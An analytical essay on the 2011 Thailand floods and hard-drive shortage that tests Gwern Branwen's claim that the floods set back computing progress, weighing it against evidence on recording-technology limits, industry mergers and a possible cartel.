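# The 2011 Thailand floods and hard-drive shortage as evidence of fragile computing supply

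## What the 2011 floods did to hard-drive production and prices

In October 2011, floodwater in central Thailand covered factories that made hard drives and their components. Worldwide drive shipments fell by about a third from one quarter to the next, and the retail price of one popular size nearly tripled within a month. The writer Gwern Branwen has since cited the episode as evidence that accidents can easily set back progress in computing hardware.

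A hard drive stores data on spinning magnetic disks. It is the cheapest bulk storage for computers and data centres, and buyers compare drives by price per gigabyte. A one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) drive at $50, for example, costs five cents a gigabyte. For about 30 years that price fell at a roughly steady exponential rate, a pattern known as Kryder's law. The yearly percentage fall is the Kryder rate. The better-known counterpart for chips is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chips are made in specialised factories called fabs, whereas a drive maker assembles motors, disks and magnetic heads, many of which it buys from other firms. Large computer makers mostly pay a contract price agreed in advance with the drive maker, while buyers who want immediate delivery pay the spot price.

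### Water in the industrial estates

Haraguchi and Lall (2013), in *Flood Risks and Impacts*, trace the flood to a La Niña event, a periodic cooling of the Pacific, which raised early-season rainfall in northern Thailand by 143%. Reservoirs were already too full to absorb more water when large tropical storms arrived in late July. The flood lasted extraordinarily long, though the rivers' peak flow was not extraordinary. The water moved down the flat Chao Phraya basin towards Bangkok and the surrounding industrial estates, many of them on flood-prone land. Between 4 and 20 October it flooded seven estates that housed 804 companies, and each estate took between 33 and 62 days to drain. The floods killed more than 800 people, and the World Bank put the damage and losses at $46.5 billion, over two-thirds of it in manufacturing.

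Western Digital, then the world's largest drive maker by units, stopped work at its two sites in the flood's path in the week of 10 October and moved what equipment it could to the upper floors. Its managers described the flooding in a call with investors on 19 October, filed as Western Digital's *Form 8-K* (2011). Water got through the defences of the Bang Pa-in estate that weekend and submerged the equipment still on the ground floors. The defences at the other site, Navanakorn, gave way the following Monday morning, and water reached the company's buildings late on Tuesday night. Toshiba's drive plant, also at Navanakorn, had stopped work on 11 October and flooded to a depth of about a metre.

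### How the shortage reached dry factories

The floods did not reach the Thai plants of Seagate, Western Digital's main rival. On 13 October the company announced that all of them were running and that staff could get to work, but it also warned that parts would run short (StorageNewsletter, *Certain Components to Be Constrained, Said Seagate*, 2011).

The motor that spins the disks was one bottleneck. The Japanese company Nidec supplied more than 70% of the world's drive motors, according to The Nation's *HDD-MAKERS WILL TAKE A HIT*. *Nidec resumes some HDD motor production* (De Maesschalck, 2011) reported that the floods damaged eight of the company's ten Thai plants. Nidec responded by raising monthly capacity from 15 million to 25 million motors in the Philippines and from 10 million to 15 million in China. This limited the fall in its motor sales, which for the quarter were about 80%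 of the previous quarter's, according to StorageNewsletter.

The floods also disrupted the supply of magnetic heads. Water flooded Western Digital's plant for sliders, the tiny components that carry the heads over the disk surface. That plant had supplied a "substantial majority" of the heads the company needed, according to Western Digital's *Form 10-Q* (2012), so its loss also threatened output at the company's assembly plant in Malaysia, which had not flooded.

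Hitachi's drive business is the clearest evidence of how far the damage spread. Its Thai assembly plants, in Prachinburi and Chonburi, lay outside the flood zone, but its shipments still fell 46% in the last quarter of 2011, compared with 51% for Western Digital and 8% for Seagate, according to StorageNewsletter's *Hitachi GST*. Market shares from the research firm IHS, reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *Seagate Back as Number One HDD Maker in 4Q11, Beating WD* (2012), imply that Hitachi's shipments fell by roughly 15 million drives. By that estimate, Hitachi and Seagate, whose factories never flooded, together account for over a third of the fall in world shipments. It is unclear why Seagate's shipments fell so much less than Hitachi's, but the difference probably lies in the companies' suppliers, stocks or bargaining power.

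By early November the research firm IDC was telling PC makers to plan for significant shortages, though some analysts had expected the industry to cope. *Thailand flooding could affect PC supplies, prices* (Robertson, 2011) quoted a mid-October email in which IDC's John Rydning called the industry's supply chain "highly redundant and remarkably resilient". Drive makers did have assembly plants in several countries, but they had far fewer places to buy motors.

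### What share of the world's drives?

Published figures for the share of production affected range from a quarter to 70%, mostly because they count different things. CDRinfo's *Thai Floods Expected To Hurt PCs In 2012* (2011) reported IDC's estimates that Thailand accounted for 40–45% of world drive production in the first half of 2011 and that the flooding had directly hit nearly half of that capacity. That is roughly 20% of world capacity. In another note, IDC estimated that the floods had directly disrupted 25% or more of world production by the fourth quarter. Reports that the floods destroyed 40% of the world's capacity therefore give Thailand's whole share instead of the part that was flooded.

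Reports that draw on IHS use "a quarter" differently, to mean Thailand's total share of world drive production, which IHS put at about 25%. This looks too low. Western Digital made about 60% of its drives in Thailand, according to CRN's *Thailand Floods To Lead To 30 Percent Shortfall Of Hard Drive Supply* (2011). Sixty percent of the 57.8 million drives it made in the quarter before the flood is about 35 million, or a fifth of the world total. The IHS figure would therefore leave only a twentieth of the world total for the combined Thai production of Toshiba, Seagate and Hitachi. Japan's trade ministry, whose estimate Haraguchi and Lall use, put Thailand's share at 43%, close to IDC's estimate.

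eWeek's *Thailand Flooding Could Impact Global HDD Production Until Spring 2012* (2011) gives the highest estimate of Thailand's share of world hard-drive assembly, about 70%. All other estimates are much lower. Someone may have confused drives with motors, since Nidec's share of the motor market is about 70%.

Shipments are a more reliable measure than shares of capacity. The table, drawn from Western Digital's *Form 8-K* (2013), gives the company's estimate of total world shipments, along with its own unit shipments and average selling price.

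| Quarter | World shipments (millions) | Western Digital shipments (millions) | Western Digital average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Sep 2011 | 176.3 | 57.8 | $46 |
| Oct–Dec 2011 | 119.1 | 28.5 | $69 |
| Jan–Mar 2012 | 146.4 | 44.2 | $68 |
| Apr–Jun 2012 | 156.7 | 71.0 | $65 |
| Jul–Sep 2012 | 139.1 | 62.5 | $62 |
| Oct–Dec 2012 | 135.7 | 59.2 | $62 |

IHS counted slightly differently and had shipments falling from 175.2 million to 123.3 million. Both counts show a drop of about 30%, which understates the lost production. StorageNewsletter's *WD* (2012) published remarks by Western Digital's chief executive that around 11 million of the drives shipped in the last quarter of 2011 came from stock built before the flood. New output was therefore nearer 108 million, against demand that the company had put at about 170 million. That gap is larger than direct flooding of 20–25% of capacity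 would produce, and the shortage of parts is the obvious candidate for the rest.

### Prices, and who got the drives

Western Digital sold 45% fewer drives in the last quarter of 2011 than in the same quarter a year earlier, at a price 47% higher, according to press reports. Compared with the quarter just before the flood, its unit sales fell 51% and its average price rose 50%, from $46 to $69, based on figures in its *Form 8-K* (2012). Seagate's average price rose less, from $55 to $68. IHS put the rise in the industry average at $51 to $66, according to Supply Chain HQ (2012).

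Retail prices rose much more steeply. The blogger mrb (2011), in *1TB Hard Drive Prices up 180% in a Month*, tracked the American online shop Newegg and found that one-terabyte drives had gone from $50 to $140, or from 5 to 14 cents per gigabyte. Larger drives rose less, from 4 to 7.2 cents per gigabyte for two-terabyte drives and from 6.7 to 8.7 cents for three-terabyte drives. HotHardware's *Mobo Manufacturers Expect Shipment Decline in Q4, But HDD Motors Spinning Up* noted that prices for large computer makers had not risen as much as retail prices, which is one reason manufacturers' average prices rose by a quarter to a half while some shop prices at least doubled.

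The makers also chose whom to supply. IDC expected them to favour big PC companies, which bought in volume, and drives for servers and corporate storage, which carried higher margins. Those corporate drives were only 7–8% of world output, so a shortage there was quick to fix, and the factories of Seagate and Hitachi, which dominated that market, had not flooded. Small PC vendors and the cheapest machines came last. Western Digital's shipments fit the forecast. Its shipments of corporate drives fell 27% from the previous quarter, notebook and desktop drives by about half, own-brand drives by 55%, and consumer-electronics drives by 67%.

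The shortage was profitable for the drive makers. Seagate (2012) reported a gross margin of 31.6% and net income of $563 million, up from $150 million a year earlier. Even Western Digital made $145 million, despite losing half its volume and taking $199 million in flood charges.

### Recovery

Western Digital's buildings at Bang Pa-in were under six feet of water, and pumping them out took until 17 November, according to Baxter's *Western Digital Offers Update on Thailand Factory Recovery Efforts and Market Effects*. One building produced a drive again on 30 November, 46 days after the flooding by the company's calendar, which was published in Maleval's *Document* (2012). Navanakorn was still under two feet of water then, and decontamination there began only on 9 December. The slider plant restarted in January 2012, and on 26 April the company said it could meet demand. Toshiba took longer.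 Its Thai plant partly restarted on 1 February, 114 days after it stopped, though the company had moved some production to the Philippines in the meantime.

Supply recovered faster than industry leaders had feared. In November 2011 Seagate's chief executive, Steve Luczo, roughly projected 120, 130, 150 and 170 million drives over four quarters, and in December Fortune's *the global supply chain so very fragile* (2011) quoted his view that the industry would not be back to normal until 2013. The world total had already reached 146 million in the first quarter of 2012. Western Digital expected its capacity to return to pre-flood levels in the quarter ending September 2012, and IHS expected the same of Thai drive production as a whole. A year after the flood, IHS declared the industry fully recovered in *Hard Drive Shipments Rebound to Record Level in 2012* (2012).

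Yet no quarter of 2012 in the table regained the 176 million drives of mid-2011. StorageNewsletter's *HDD High Prices and Short Supplies Lingering* (2012) reported that in February IHS had forecast 178 million for the third quarter and 185 million for the fourth. Both forecasts were too high by around 40 million or more. Weak demand seems to be the main reason. StorageNewsletter's *WD* (2012) reported that Western Digital cut its estimate of world shipments for the September quarter from 157 million to 140 million, citing muted demand and customers running down their stocks. High prices may also have put off some buyers, but by then the factories could have made more drives than the market bought.

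Prices were slower to come down. The industry average was still $66 in the first quarter of 2012, partly because PC makers had signed annual contracts at the height of the shortage that fixed high prices for the rest of the year. Western Digital's average price of $62 at the end of 2012 overstates how expensive a given drive remained, because the company had by then acquired Hitachi's drive business and was selling a larger share of higher-priced corporate models.

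### Whether the makers left Thailand

Most manufacturers stayed at first. In January 2012, Japan's trade promotion agency surveyed 50 companies, from all industries, that the floods had directly hit. Haraguchi and Lall report that 78% were continuing at the same site and 16% had moved elsewhere, and that some of those that stayed could not afford to move. In an earlier survey, from late 2011, 44% of 67 companies said they were considering moving production. By June 2012, 62 of the 839 factories in the seven estates (about 7%) had closed permanently, and 40% were back to full production. These figures all date from within eight months of the flood, too early to show whether production gradually moved to other countries.

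Toshiba decided to close its flooded plant. Western Digital had acquired the building and in May 2012 had still not decided whether to keep it. IHS noted that drive and component makers had shifted some production abroad. Western Digital rebuilt on the same two estates in Thailand, but also began making sliders in Malaysia so that another flood at Bang Pa-in would not cut off most of its supply of heads.

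## Gwern's argument that computing progress is easily set back

Gwern Branwen wrote *Slowing Moore's Law* in 2012, while hard drives were still expensive, and kept adding to it for years. Most of it is about chip factories, but it also discusses hard drives because the floods let him calculate how much progress an industry had lost to an accident.

### From chip factories to brain emulation

Gwern argues for four linked claims. The pace of Moore's law affects which kinds of software people can create, especially AI. A small number of plants make most of the world's chips. Those plants are highly vulnerable, though not to small groups such as terrorists. Governments could therefore slow Moore's law by regulating the plants.

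Gwern links hardware to AI by comparing two ways to build a human-level machine intelligence. One is whole brain emulation, scanning a brain in fine detail and running the copy as a program. Gwern took this to be fairly straightforward engineering that would need enormous computing power. The estimates he cites range from 10¹⁸ operations per second, if modeling neurons in groups is enough, to 10⁴³, if the program has to track individual molecules. On the projections he used, supercomputers would reach the lower figure in 2019 and the higher one in 2111. The other way is to design an AI from scratch, which might need just as much power but could need far less if someone found efficient algorithms. Slower progress in hardware therefore makes emulation less likely to come first, while slower progress in algorithms makes it more likely. Slowing both might only postpone both kinds of machine intelligence.

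The order matters only if emulations are dangerous, and in his essay Gwern says little about that except that people often regard them as untrustworthy. After a reader complained about this on the forum Hacker News, Gwern (2013) replied in the thread on *Slowing Moore's Law* by quoting a paper's warning that emulations could copy themselves freely, run faster than people, outnumber them and push most wages below subsistence. He also played down the motive, writing that only about 100 of his 7,900 words dealt with it and that an Intel shareholder worried about unlikely disasters could have written much the same essay.

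Gwern does not argue that anyone should slow Moore's law, a case he says he "cannot make nor will make here". He says slowing it would make processors more expensive for poor countries and reduce economic growth, which also kills people. His emulation argument is also out of date in one respect. Today's AI systems are designed from scratch but need huge amounts of compute, so slower hardware would now hold back the approach he expected it to favour.

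### Why he expected chip making to stay concentrated

Moore's law had held for more than 60 years when Gwern wrote, but he argues that this is weak evidence that it is hard to stop, because nobody had seriously tried. Over those decades no major war had reached the chip industries of Japan, Taiwan or the United States, and the American government had subsidised the research. Accidents matter so much to his case because they are the closest thing to a test of how the trend would withstand serious resistance.

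Gwern's evidence that chipmaking is concentrated is mostly the rising cost of chip factories, or fabs. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010, and by 2012 estimates for a single fab at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, had passed $9 billion. Gwern quotes an investor who thought the cost was doubling every three years. The figures he lists up to 2012 imply a doubling about every five years, but even that rate drives out smaller firms. He reproduces a count of 20 manufacturers making chips with 130-nanometre features, an old standard, but only five making them at 20–22 nanometres, then the newest. TSMC's revenue in 2010 was $14 billion, and he doubted that a company of that size could survive losing one or two fabs.

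Gwern argues that economies of scale in chip making are so large that companies will keep concentrating production in giant plants for as long as they can. He calls this the Scale Thesis, and uses it to answer the objection that giant plants are only slightly cheaper, so chipmakers under regulation would simply switch to many small ones. He argues that any such switch would raise prices and slow development, so regulators who wanted slower progress would get it whether or not chipmakers switched.

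Part of Gwern's argument rests on the experience curve, the tendency of unit costs to fall as a producer's cumulative output grows. In its usual form, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the unit cost by a fixed percentage. Gwern cites a database in which researchers found this pattern in about 60 technologies. He also cites one of the first computers, built at Princeton in the 1940s. Its engineers chose a mass-market vacuum tube, the 6J6, over costlier tubes sold as long-lasting, and found that the tubes made in the largest numbers were the most reliable. If chips work the same way, research alone cannot keep Moore's law going, because price cuts come only with mass production.

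### The two-year calculation

On 28 March 2011, Gwern bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51, one of the cheapest then on sale. He took Kryder's law to mean that prices halve every 12 months, so a three-terabyte drive should have cost about $50 by March 2012. The cheapest one cost $200, four times the expected price. Since prices should take two years to fall that far, he concluded that the floods had set Kryder's law back by two years.

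Gwern used gigabytes per dollar for his forecasts. He had bought storage at 29 gigabytes per dollar and expected to get 59 a year later, but found only 15. The price had roughly doubled instead of halving, which reversed an earlier halving.

The estimated setback depends surprisingly little on the assumed rate of improvement. Komorowski's *History of HDD Cost* found that over 30 years the storage a dollar could buy had doubled every 14 months, rather than the assumed 12. At that rate, the expected improvement is smaller but each lost doubling takes longer to recover, and the setback is about 26 months. Using a different drive lowers the estimate by a similar amount. The best value at Newegg in March 2012, a two-terabyte drive at $120, gives a setback of about 22 months.

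The starting price matters much more. Gwern's drive cost 3.4 cents per gigabyte in March 2011, whereas the two-terabyte drives that the blogger mrb tracked on Newegg cost 4 cents per gigabyte half a year later, just before the floods. Either Gwern had found a bargain or prices had already stopped falling, and either way the floods cannot account for the full two years. With mrb's starting price and the same assumed halving every 12 months, the setback by March 2012 was roughly 12 to 14 months.

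The March 2012 price is also a problem for the calculation because drives were scarce then. A high price during a shortage does not mean that the industry has lost the ability to make cheap drives. At that point the calculation could not distinguish lost progress from a temporary shortage, but later prices could.

### Four forecasts and no catch-up

Gwern doubted that hard-drive prices would catch up with their old trend after the shortage, partly because industry forecasters did not expect prices to return to their 2011 level until 2014. If drive makers' engineers had kept working through the shortage, they would have had a backlog of improvements ready when the factories reopened, and prices would then have fallen faster than usual until they returned to the old trend.

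The first few months fitted his view. By August 2012 a three-terabyte drive had dropped from $200 to $150, about what half a year of the old trend would produce, so the gap was still two years. Gwern then made four forecasts, assuming that prices would halve every year from the new, higher level, with no catch-up. The table compares his forecasts with what he later found. Its last column continues the old trend of yearly halving from his March 2011 purchase, as if there had been no flood.

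| Date | Gwern's forecast (GB per dollar) | Actual (GB per dollar) | Old trend (GB per dollar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.55 | 22.34 | 118 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 23.25 | 157 |
| March 2014 | 53.57 | 30 | 235 |
| August 2014 | 78.95 | 33 | 314 |

All four forecasts were too optimistic, by a growing margin. The first missed only narrowly, because he had allowed a range of 24–30 gigabytes per dollar. By August 2014 a dollar bought less than half what he had predicted, and only about 12% more than he had got for it in March 2011. From August 2012 to August 2014 the price per gigabyte fell by about 22% a year instead of 50%.

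Gwern took his forecasting errors as support for his argument. If the industry had been resilient, prices would have fallen faster than he forecast. He wrote that, if anything, he had underestimated the slowdown. He quotes *Farming Hard Drives* (2013) by Backblaze, an online backup company that did not get back to the price it had paid in September 2011 until September 2013. He also thought chip fabs were unlikely to be much more robust than drive factories.

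Gwern is right that the figures rule out a catch-up by 2014, but they also count against a two-year setback. A one-off delay would leave prices a constant two years behind the old trend. On Gwern's assumption of yearly halving, the gap grew from about 2.4 years in March 2013 to 3.3 years in August 2014, long after the factories had reopened. The rate of improvement itself had slowed, and a flood is not an obvious cause.

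The experience curve, which Gwern connects with the missing catch-up, does not explain much of it. Manufacturers did lose some practice by making fewer drives in 2011 and 2012. But Western Digital's estimates of world shipments imply a shortfall of roughly 88 million drives over the three quarters after the flood, against demand of about 170 million a quarter. That is about half of one quarter's output, so if costs fall with cumulative production, the industry lost several weeks of learning.

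Gwern noted mergers as another possible explanation for the slower fall in prices, since they had reduced the industry from scores of manufacturers to three. Mergers concentrated production in fewer places, which made the flood more disruptive, and also weakened the pressure to cut prices. The weaker competition would have slowed price falls even without the flood, so the flood was only partly responsible.

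### The memory-chip accidents

Gwern also cites accidents at companies that make or supply memory chips, which are closer to his subject than hard drives are. On 4 July 1993 an explosion stopped a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, that had supplied about 60% of the world's cresol epoxy resin, used for the plastic casing of memory chips. Within weeks the average spot price of memory rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte, according to *REAL CHIP SHORTAGE OR JUST A PANIC*, a 1993 newspaper report that Gwern quotes. Big computer makers with long-term contracts faced much smaller increases, as they did with hard drives in 2011. Gwern adds that memory prices stopped falling in about 1993 and stayed level until about 1997, which he takes as a sign that the accident had lasting effects, though he concedes that its impact is hard to judge.

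The sources he quotes give good reasons to think it was small. The analyst Jim Handy wrote in *Fire at SK hynix Plant in Wuxi, China* (2013) that the industry had identified plenty of substitutes for the resin within a week. He wrote that the fire turned a mild memory shortage into a severe one, but that "other factors were at play" in making it last until the end of 1995. The newspaper report quoted experts who had expected a shortage even without the fire, because new PCs had about twice as much memory as a year earlier and a price war was increasing sales. It also mentioned that processors did not need the resin because they came in ceramic cases.

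Reports from the time suggest that panic caused most of the price jump. Tech Monitor pointed out that other resin makers were running well below capacity and that chipmakers probably had stocks. By December the Sumitomo plant was working again and the feared shortage had not happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted* (1993) attributed the rise in memory prices to anticipation of the shortage.

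Gwern gives more weight to an accident at Toshiba, which he cites with the floods as proof that "yes, progress is fragile". On 8 December 2010, the voltage at the company's Yokkaichi plant dropped for 0.07 seconds. The plant made flash memory, which is used in phones and memory cards, and the dip stopped some of its machines and ruined chips being processed. Toshiba warned that its shipments could fall by as much as 20% through February. Michael Yang of the research firm iSuppli estimated that this would cut the worldwide supply of flash memory by 7.5% over the same period.

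Gwern presents these estimates as results, writing that the dip "cut production for the quarter by 20%". He is more careful in his notes, which include Yang's view that "the impact for the year is nothing" and another analyst's opinion that Toshiba had given a worst case. A third analyst, however, expected the outage to reduce the 2011 supply by 3–5%. Charette reported in *A 0.07-Second Power Problem at Toshiba Chip-Plant* (2010) that the plant was close to normal operation by the afternoon of 10 December.

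Handy's firm, Objective Analysis, was also sceptical. It argued in StorageNewsletter's *Toshiba NAND Fab Suffers Power Outage Last Week* (2010) that machines work on only a small share of a fab's chips at any moment, and it expected world supply to dip by just 2–3% for two months. Contract prices did rise by 3–11% in the first half of December, according to TrendForce's *1H'Dec. mainstream MLC NAND Flash contract price rebounded 3-11%* (2010), although some buyers were restocking at the same time.

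Objective Analysis gave an earlier example that counts against Gwern's argument. After a power cut at a Samsung memory plant in August 2007, flash prices rose from $7.85 to $8.65 per gigabyte. Within a month there was a glut, and over the next 16 months the price fell to $0.80. This shock to a concentrated chip industry had no visible lasting effect on prices, unlike the 2011 shock to hard drives.

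Some of Gwern's other cases involved heavier losses. A 13-minute power cut in June 2019 at a plant run by Toshiba and Western Digital cut world flash output that quarter by an estimated 16%, though he does not trace what happened to prices afterwards. In 2000 a small fire at a Philips chip plant in New Mexico delayed deliveries to the phone makers Nokia and Ericsson. Nokia acted as soon as it understood that the delay would last for weeks or months, but Ericsson had no alternative plan and lost around half a billion dollars. These accidents show that a minor fault at one plant can hurt customers on another continent, but they don't show that chips improved more slowly as a result. The hard-drive shortage is Gwern's only evidence that a disruption slowed progress.

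### Who could slow chip making

Regulation would fail if companies could make advanced chips in secret. Gwern thought this implausible because a fab is enormous and uses conspicuous amounts of power and water. He cited nuclear weapons as a precedent. He counted only eight countries that had them 67 years after Hiroshima, though many people in the 1940s had thought their spread inevitable. He inferred that governments can suppress the most advanced technologies more easily than old and simple ones.

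Gwern was much less confident that governments would agree to try. China was building up its own chip industry, and he thought its government was very unlikely to join a plan that threatened economic growth. An earlier writer, Berglas, had proposed banning the production of faster chips to prevent AI, but later decided that restricting hardware would not work.

Gwern concluded that a nation or coalition of nations could cause such a slowdown, but that terrorists and other small groups could not. He was almost certain, though, that no country would ever attack fabs militarily to delay AI. Others have since supported regulating chip production, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bases its plan for monitoring AI chips on the same premise, that the supply chain is narrow.

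### A second verdict against the floods

Like Gwern, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber blamed the floods for the slower fall in storage prices. In May 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published their survey of computing trends, *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. They wanted to correct the impression that every information technology improves exponentially. Hard drives were one of their counterexamples, because the cost per gigabyte had risen after the floods and been "comparatively flat" since. They wrote that physics had ended the exponential rise in processor clock speeds, while natural disaster had slowed the fall in storage costs, "at least for now".

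Their evidence was a price chart and comments from companies hurt by the shortage, and they did not test any other explanation. Two of their other charts suggest that one was needed. The amount of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, that a dollar could buy had also been growing more slowly, and so had the amount of SRAM, a faster kind of memory. SRAM's growth slowed from about 1990, and DRAM's began to slow well before the floods reached Thailand's drive factories.

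## Did the floods cause the lasting slowdown in storage prices?

When Gwern posted his essay on an online forum in 2012, a reader objected that the floods had damaged factories but left research into better drives largely unaffected. The reader therefore saw no reason why drives in 2013, once the factories had reopened and the market had settled, should cost more per gigabyte than the trend from 1990 to 2010 implied.

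In *Mergers and Innovation*, Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2019) compared the years before and after 2012 and found that research spending rose as a share of revenue at Western Digital, Seagate and Toshiba. In December 2011, while still cleaning up its Thai plants, Western Digital set up a research centre in Taiwan for solid-state drives, which store data on flash chips.

Backblaze's purchase records show that the forecast was wrong. In September 2011 the company was paying about $130 for a three-terabyte Hitachi drive, or 4.4 cents per gigabyte. By November the same drive cost $249. Backblaze switched to other brands, took external drives out of their cases and had friends and customers buy drives for it. These measures kept its average price at or below 6.4 cents, but it did not pay 4.4 cents again until September 2013. If its price had kept falling as it had since 2009, the company would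 have been paying about 2.2 cents by then.

Prices started to fall again, but more slowly. The table combines figures from three Backblaze reports, including *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* (2022).

| Period | Backblaze's price per gigabyte | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 to September 2011 | 11 cents to 4.4 cents | about 30% |
| September 2011 to September 2013 | 4.4 cents at both ends | none |
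| January 2015 to January 2017 | about 4 cents to 3 cents | about 14% |
| 2017 to November 2022 | 3.3 cents to 1.44 cents | about 13% |

Backblaze gives the last figure as "over 9% per year", which is the total fall divided by the number of years. Compounded like the other rates here, it is about 13% a year. Either way, the old trend had not returned more than a decade after the floods.

### Signs of a slowdown before the floods

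The main case against blaming the floods comes from David Rosenthal, an engineer who worked on digital preservation at Stanford's library. In *Talk at Storage Valley Supper Club*, Rosenthal (2014) put the historic Kryder rate, the annual fall in storage prices, at 30–40%. At that rate, the first few years account for nearly all the cost of keeping data forever, but below about 20% the total rises steeply. He read a graph of drive prices by Preeti Gupta of the University of California, Santa Cruz, as showing that the rate had already dropped in 2010, the year before the floods. By 2014, he said, storage cost about seven times what it would have if the earlier trend had continued.

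The factor of seven depends on a steep earlier trend. With a Kryder rate of 30%, prices in 2014 would have been only four or five times the level the trend predicted, even if they had not fallen at all since 2010. A factor of seven requires an earlier rate of around 40% or more, which is the top of Rosenthal's own range.

The date is also doubtful. *Trends in Computing* (2011), which tracks prices in Canadian dollars, shows storage per dollar growing exponentially until late 2011. Backblaze's records also show no break in 2010. Its price fell by about 26% a year in 2009 and 2010, and by roughly as much in the first eight months of 2011. But Backblaze's pre-flood decline of 30% a year was well below the 45% implied by Komorowski's 30-year average, so some slowing had probably happened by then, though it's hard to date to a particular year.

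Rosenthal was already collecting reasons to expect higher drive prices in August 2011, two months before the water reached the factories (Rosenthal, 2011), so he at least did not invent his explanation afterwards. One reason was a report that China's limits on rare earth exports would raise drive prices by 5–10% that year, though he thought this was a minor factor.

Rosenthal's forecasts were also more accurate than Gwern's. He and Gupta projected prices from 2014 using two rates of decline, the 20% a year that the industry expected and a more pessimistic 10%. Three years later, Rosenthal compared the projections with Backblaze's prices. He read these off a chart as about 5 cents in 2013 and half that in 2017, a decline between the two projected rates. Backblaze has since put its 2017 price at about 3 cents, which would make the decline close to the pessimistic rate.

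### Why drives stopped getting cheaper so quickly

Rosenthal's main explanation is technical. Drives get cheaper mostly because manufacturers fit more bits onto each disk. Each recording technology improves quickly and then levels off, so the long, smooth fall in prices came from a series of technologies, each taking over as the last one levelled off. The next was to be heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR). Very small bits lose their magnetisation easily unless the disk's coating resists change, and an ordinary recording head is too weak to write on such a coating. A HAMR drive briefly heats each spot with a tiny laser so that the head can write on it.

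Manufacturers found HAMR extremely hard to mass-produce and repeatedly delayed its release. Rosenthal adds that each change of technology costs more than the last, so makers have to sell each generation for longer to earn their money back.

The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* shows how far disk density had fallen behind expectations. In 2009 Mark Kryder, the former Seagate research chief for whom the law is named, predicted that by 2020 a small two-disk drive would hold more than 40 terabytes, or 20 per disk. In late 2014 such disks typically held half a terabyte, so meeting the prediction would have taken a fortyfold increase in six years.

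Density matters so much because it accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in prices over two decades, according to *BIts per square inch vs. Dollars per GB* (Rosenthal, 2012). Rosenthal suggests that the other quarter came from economies of scale, better manufacturing and shrinking profit margins, and he thought all of these had reversed by 2012. If they had only stopped helping while density kept improving at its old pace, prices would still have fallen by about 23–32% a year, which is three-quarters of a 30–40% Kryder rate, with compounding. Backblaze's price fell by only 13–14% a year, so either density improved much more slowly or the other factors kept getting worse for years. The Register's figures suggest that density slowed.

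None of this has an obvious connection with the floods. They closed assembly plants and a plant making sliders for a few months, which wouldn't have made it harder to fit a laser onto a recording head. The drive makers were also earning more than before, so they probably didn't cut research for lack of money.

### Mergers and margins

Like Gwern, Rosenthal also blames the shrinking number of manufacturers, which he put at "a little over 2" in 2014.

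The mergers were already planned about six months before the factories flooded, so the floods did not cause them. Western Digital agreed to buy Hitachi's drive business on 7 March 2011, and Seagate announced on 19 April that it would buy Samsung's. Seagate completed its purchase in December 2011 and Western Digital in March 2012. There were five major makers before the floods, and the number fell to three while the industry was recovering. Rosenthal dated this change too early when he wrote in 2012 that only two had been left before the floods. Western Digital and Seagate ended up with about 40% of the market each and Toshiba with 20%.

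This timing makes it hard to separate the effects of the mergers and the floods. Nakata, Sawada and Wakamori (2020) connect the two in *Robustness of Production Networks Against Economic Disasters*. They argue that the floods triggered a "de facto cartel", citing prices that stayed high and shipments that stayed low long after the factories had reopened. Nakata, Sawada and another co-author explain the reasoning in a chapter of *Key Messages*, published by ERIA, an economic research institute for South-East and East Asia.

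Their starting point is a standard model in which *n* identical firms each decide how much to produce. The price falls in a straight line as total output *Q* rises, so that *P* = *a* − *bQ*, and each drive costs *c* to make. The firms then end up with

- a price of (*a* + *nc*)/(*n* + 1)
- a total output of *n*(*a* − *c*)/((*n* + 1)*b*).

Stronger demand means a larger *a*, which raises both price and output. After the floods the price was higher but output was lower, so stronger demand cannot be the whole explanation. These changes are consistent with the firms starting to act together as a monopoly, which would have raised the price to (*a* + *c*)/2 and reduced output to (*a* − *c*)/(2*b*).

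The mergers are also consistent with the evidence, without any collusion. In the same formulas, cutting the number of firms, *n*, from five to three lowers output by 10% and raises the margin between price and cost by half. The evidence is also limited to average prices per drive, which can stay level while the price per gigabyte falls, because each drive holds more. In their chapter for ERIA, Nakata and his co-authors call the cartel a hypothesis and say that they would need much more detailed data to show that it existed.

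Even with a cartel, higher margins would explain only a small part of the slowdown. Seagate's gross margin reached 31.6% at the height of the shortage. Even if Seagate had been selling drives at cost before then, reaching that margin would have raised its prices by 46%. A Kryder rate of 30% would cancel that increase in a little over a year. Margins would have had to keep rising throughout the decade to hold the rate down for that long.

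A lack of competition could do more lasting damage by making companies innovate less. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2020) estimated a model of the industry in which companies choose when to merge, invest or leave, and concluded that blocking mergers once only three makers remain is about right. In slides on the same study, Igami and Uetake (2019) simulated stricter rules. Blocking mergers once five makers remained, which would have stopped the 2011 deals, produced about 50 innovations over the whole period instead of 49. This suggests that the mergers did little harm, but it is weak evidence about Kryder's law. The model takes the industry-wide improvement in density as given and covers only each company's efforts to lower its own costs (Igami and Uetake, 2016, an earlier draft), so it can't show whether the mergers slowed that improvement.

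Bennato and colleagues looked more directly at what happened after the mergers and found no general decline in innovation. Compared with makers of solid-state drives, Seagate did better after its merger, with more research and lower prices per gigabyte on its new models. Western Digital's research spending rose, but its prices per gigabyte compared badly. One possible reason is that China's competition authority made Western Digital run Hitachi's business separately, with duplicate research, production and sales, and the two did not fully combine until October 2015. One weakness of the price comparison is that it uses Amazon prices from May 2017, even for models launched years earlier. Bennato and colleagues also do not claim that the mergers caused the changes.

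The evidence that market power was the main cause of the slowdown is thin. *Technological Stagnation or Rising Market Power* (Takahashi, Takayama and Toyama, 2025) attributes a similar halt in the decline of Japanese computer hardware prices to stalled technology.

### Falling demand for PCs

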